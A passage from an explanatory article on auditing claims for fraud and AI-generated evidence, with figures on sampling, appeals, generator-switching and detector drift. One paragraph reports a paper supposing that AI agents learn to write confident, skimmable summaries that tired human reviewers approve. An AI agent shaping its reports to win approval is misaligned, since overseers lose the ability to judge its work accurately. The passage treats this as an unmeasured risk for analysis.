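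Neither rule shows how many false claims were approved without a flag. To estimate that, a company has to investigate a random sample of approved cases. Worledge and colleagues did this with 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted judgment and the defendant hadn't contested the claim. They found that the court should have refused 4% outright and reduced the award in another 10%. Given the sample size, the true share it should have refused could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, so even 2% would mean hundreds of wrong judgments.

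That audit took roughly 130 hours. Three people assessed each case and each spent about 14 minutes on it, compared with about four minutes for court staff. The audit looked for defects in the paperwork, so a consistent forgery could have passed both reviews. An audit for fabricated evidence has to include outside checks. It also has to be large if fakes are rare, because finding none in 300 approved claims is still consistent with a rate of up to about 1%.

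An appeal lets an honest person supply what the first decision lacked, such as the original file or a witness. But only 6% of defendants respond to debt collection suits in the Los Angeles court. If customers appealed at that rate, about 300 of the 4,950 people wrongly flagged in the insurance example would appeal, and the other 4,650 would have to rely on someone else noticing the mistake. Customers waiting for money may well be more persistent than people facing a debt suit. Still, a low number of appeals doesn't prove that a company's refusals are right. Customer appeals also can't reveal wrongful payments, since a forger who has been paid has no reason to appeal.

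### How submitters adapt

Submitters can learn what to avoid from any fixed rule. If an insurer verifies every claim above £1,000, a forger can claim £950, just as some employees already keep fake receipts below the limits for automatic approval.

Switching generators works the same way. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes from one generator and 20% from another, and 80% of forgers use the first. The detector catches 76% of all fakes. If half of the first generator's users switch to the second, the same detector catches 48%. The insurer sees fewer flags and may wrongly conclude that fraud has fallen.

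Accuracy can also drop without deliberate evasion when new generators appear. Community Forensics, an open detector, was 89.2% accurate according to its developers, but 75% accurate in a later independent test. In Ali's test, on images from a generator released after the detector was trained, it was 53.7% accurate and caught only 7.5% of the fakes. Lowering its threshold would have helped, but a user would have needed examples from the new generator to know that.

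AI agents can adapt to their reviewers without intending to deceive anyone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers quickly approve fluent explanations, developers train the agent on those approvals, and the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure it. If it does happen, a reviewer's past record would be a poor guide to future performance.

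Some error rates fall over time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports the reverse of the SLED-1400 ranking, though for pictures of faces rather than damage. A company that chose human reviewers because of an old test might now do better with a newer model, at least for some kinds of picture.

Random audits are harder to evade than fixed rules because a submitter can't tell which claims the company will check. Their effectiveness still depends on how the company checks a claim. Asking the submitter to return the broken mug will keep working as image generators improve, but asking for a second photo may not.
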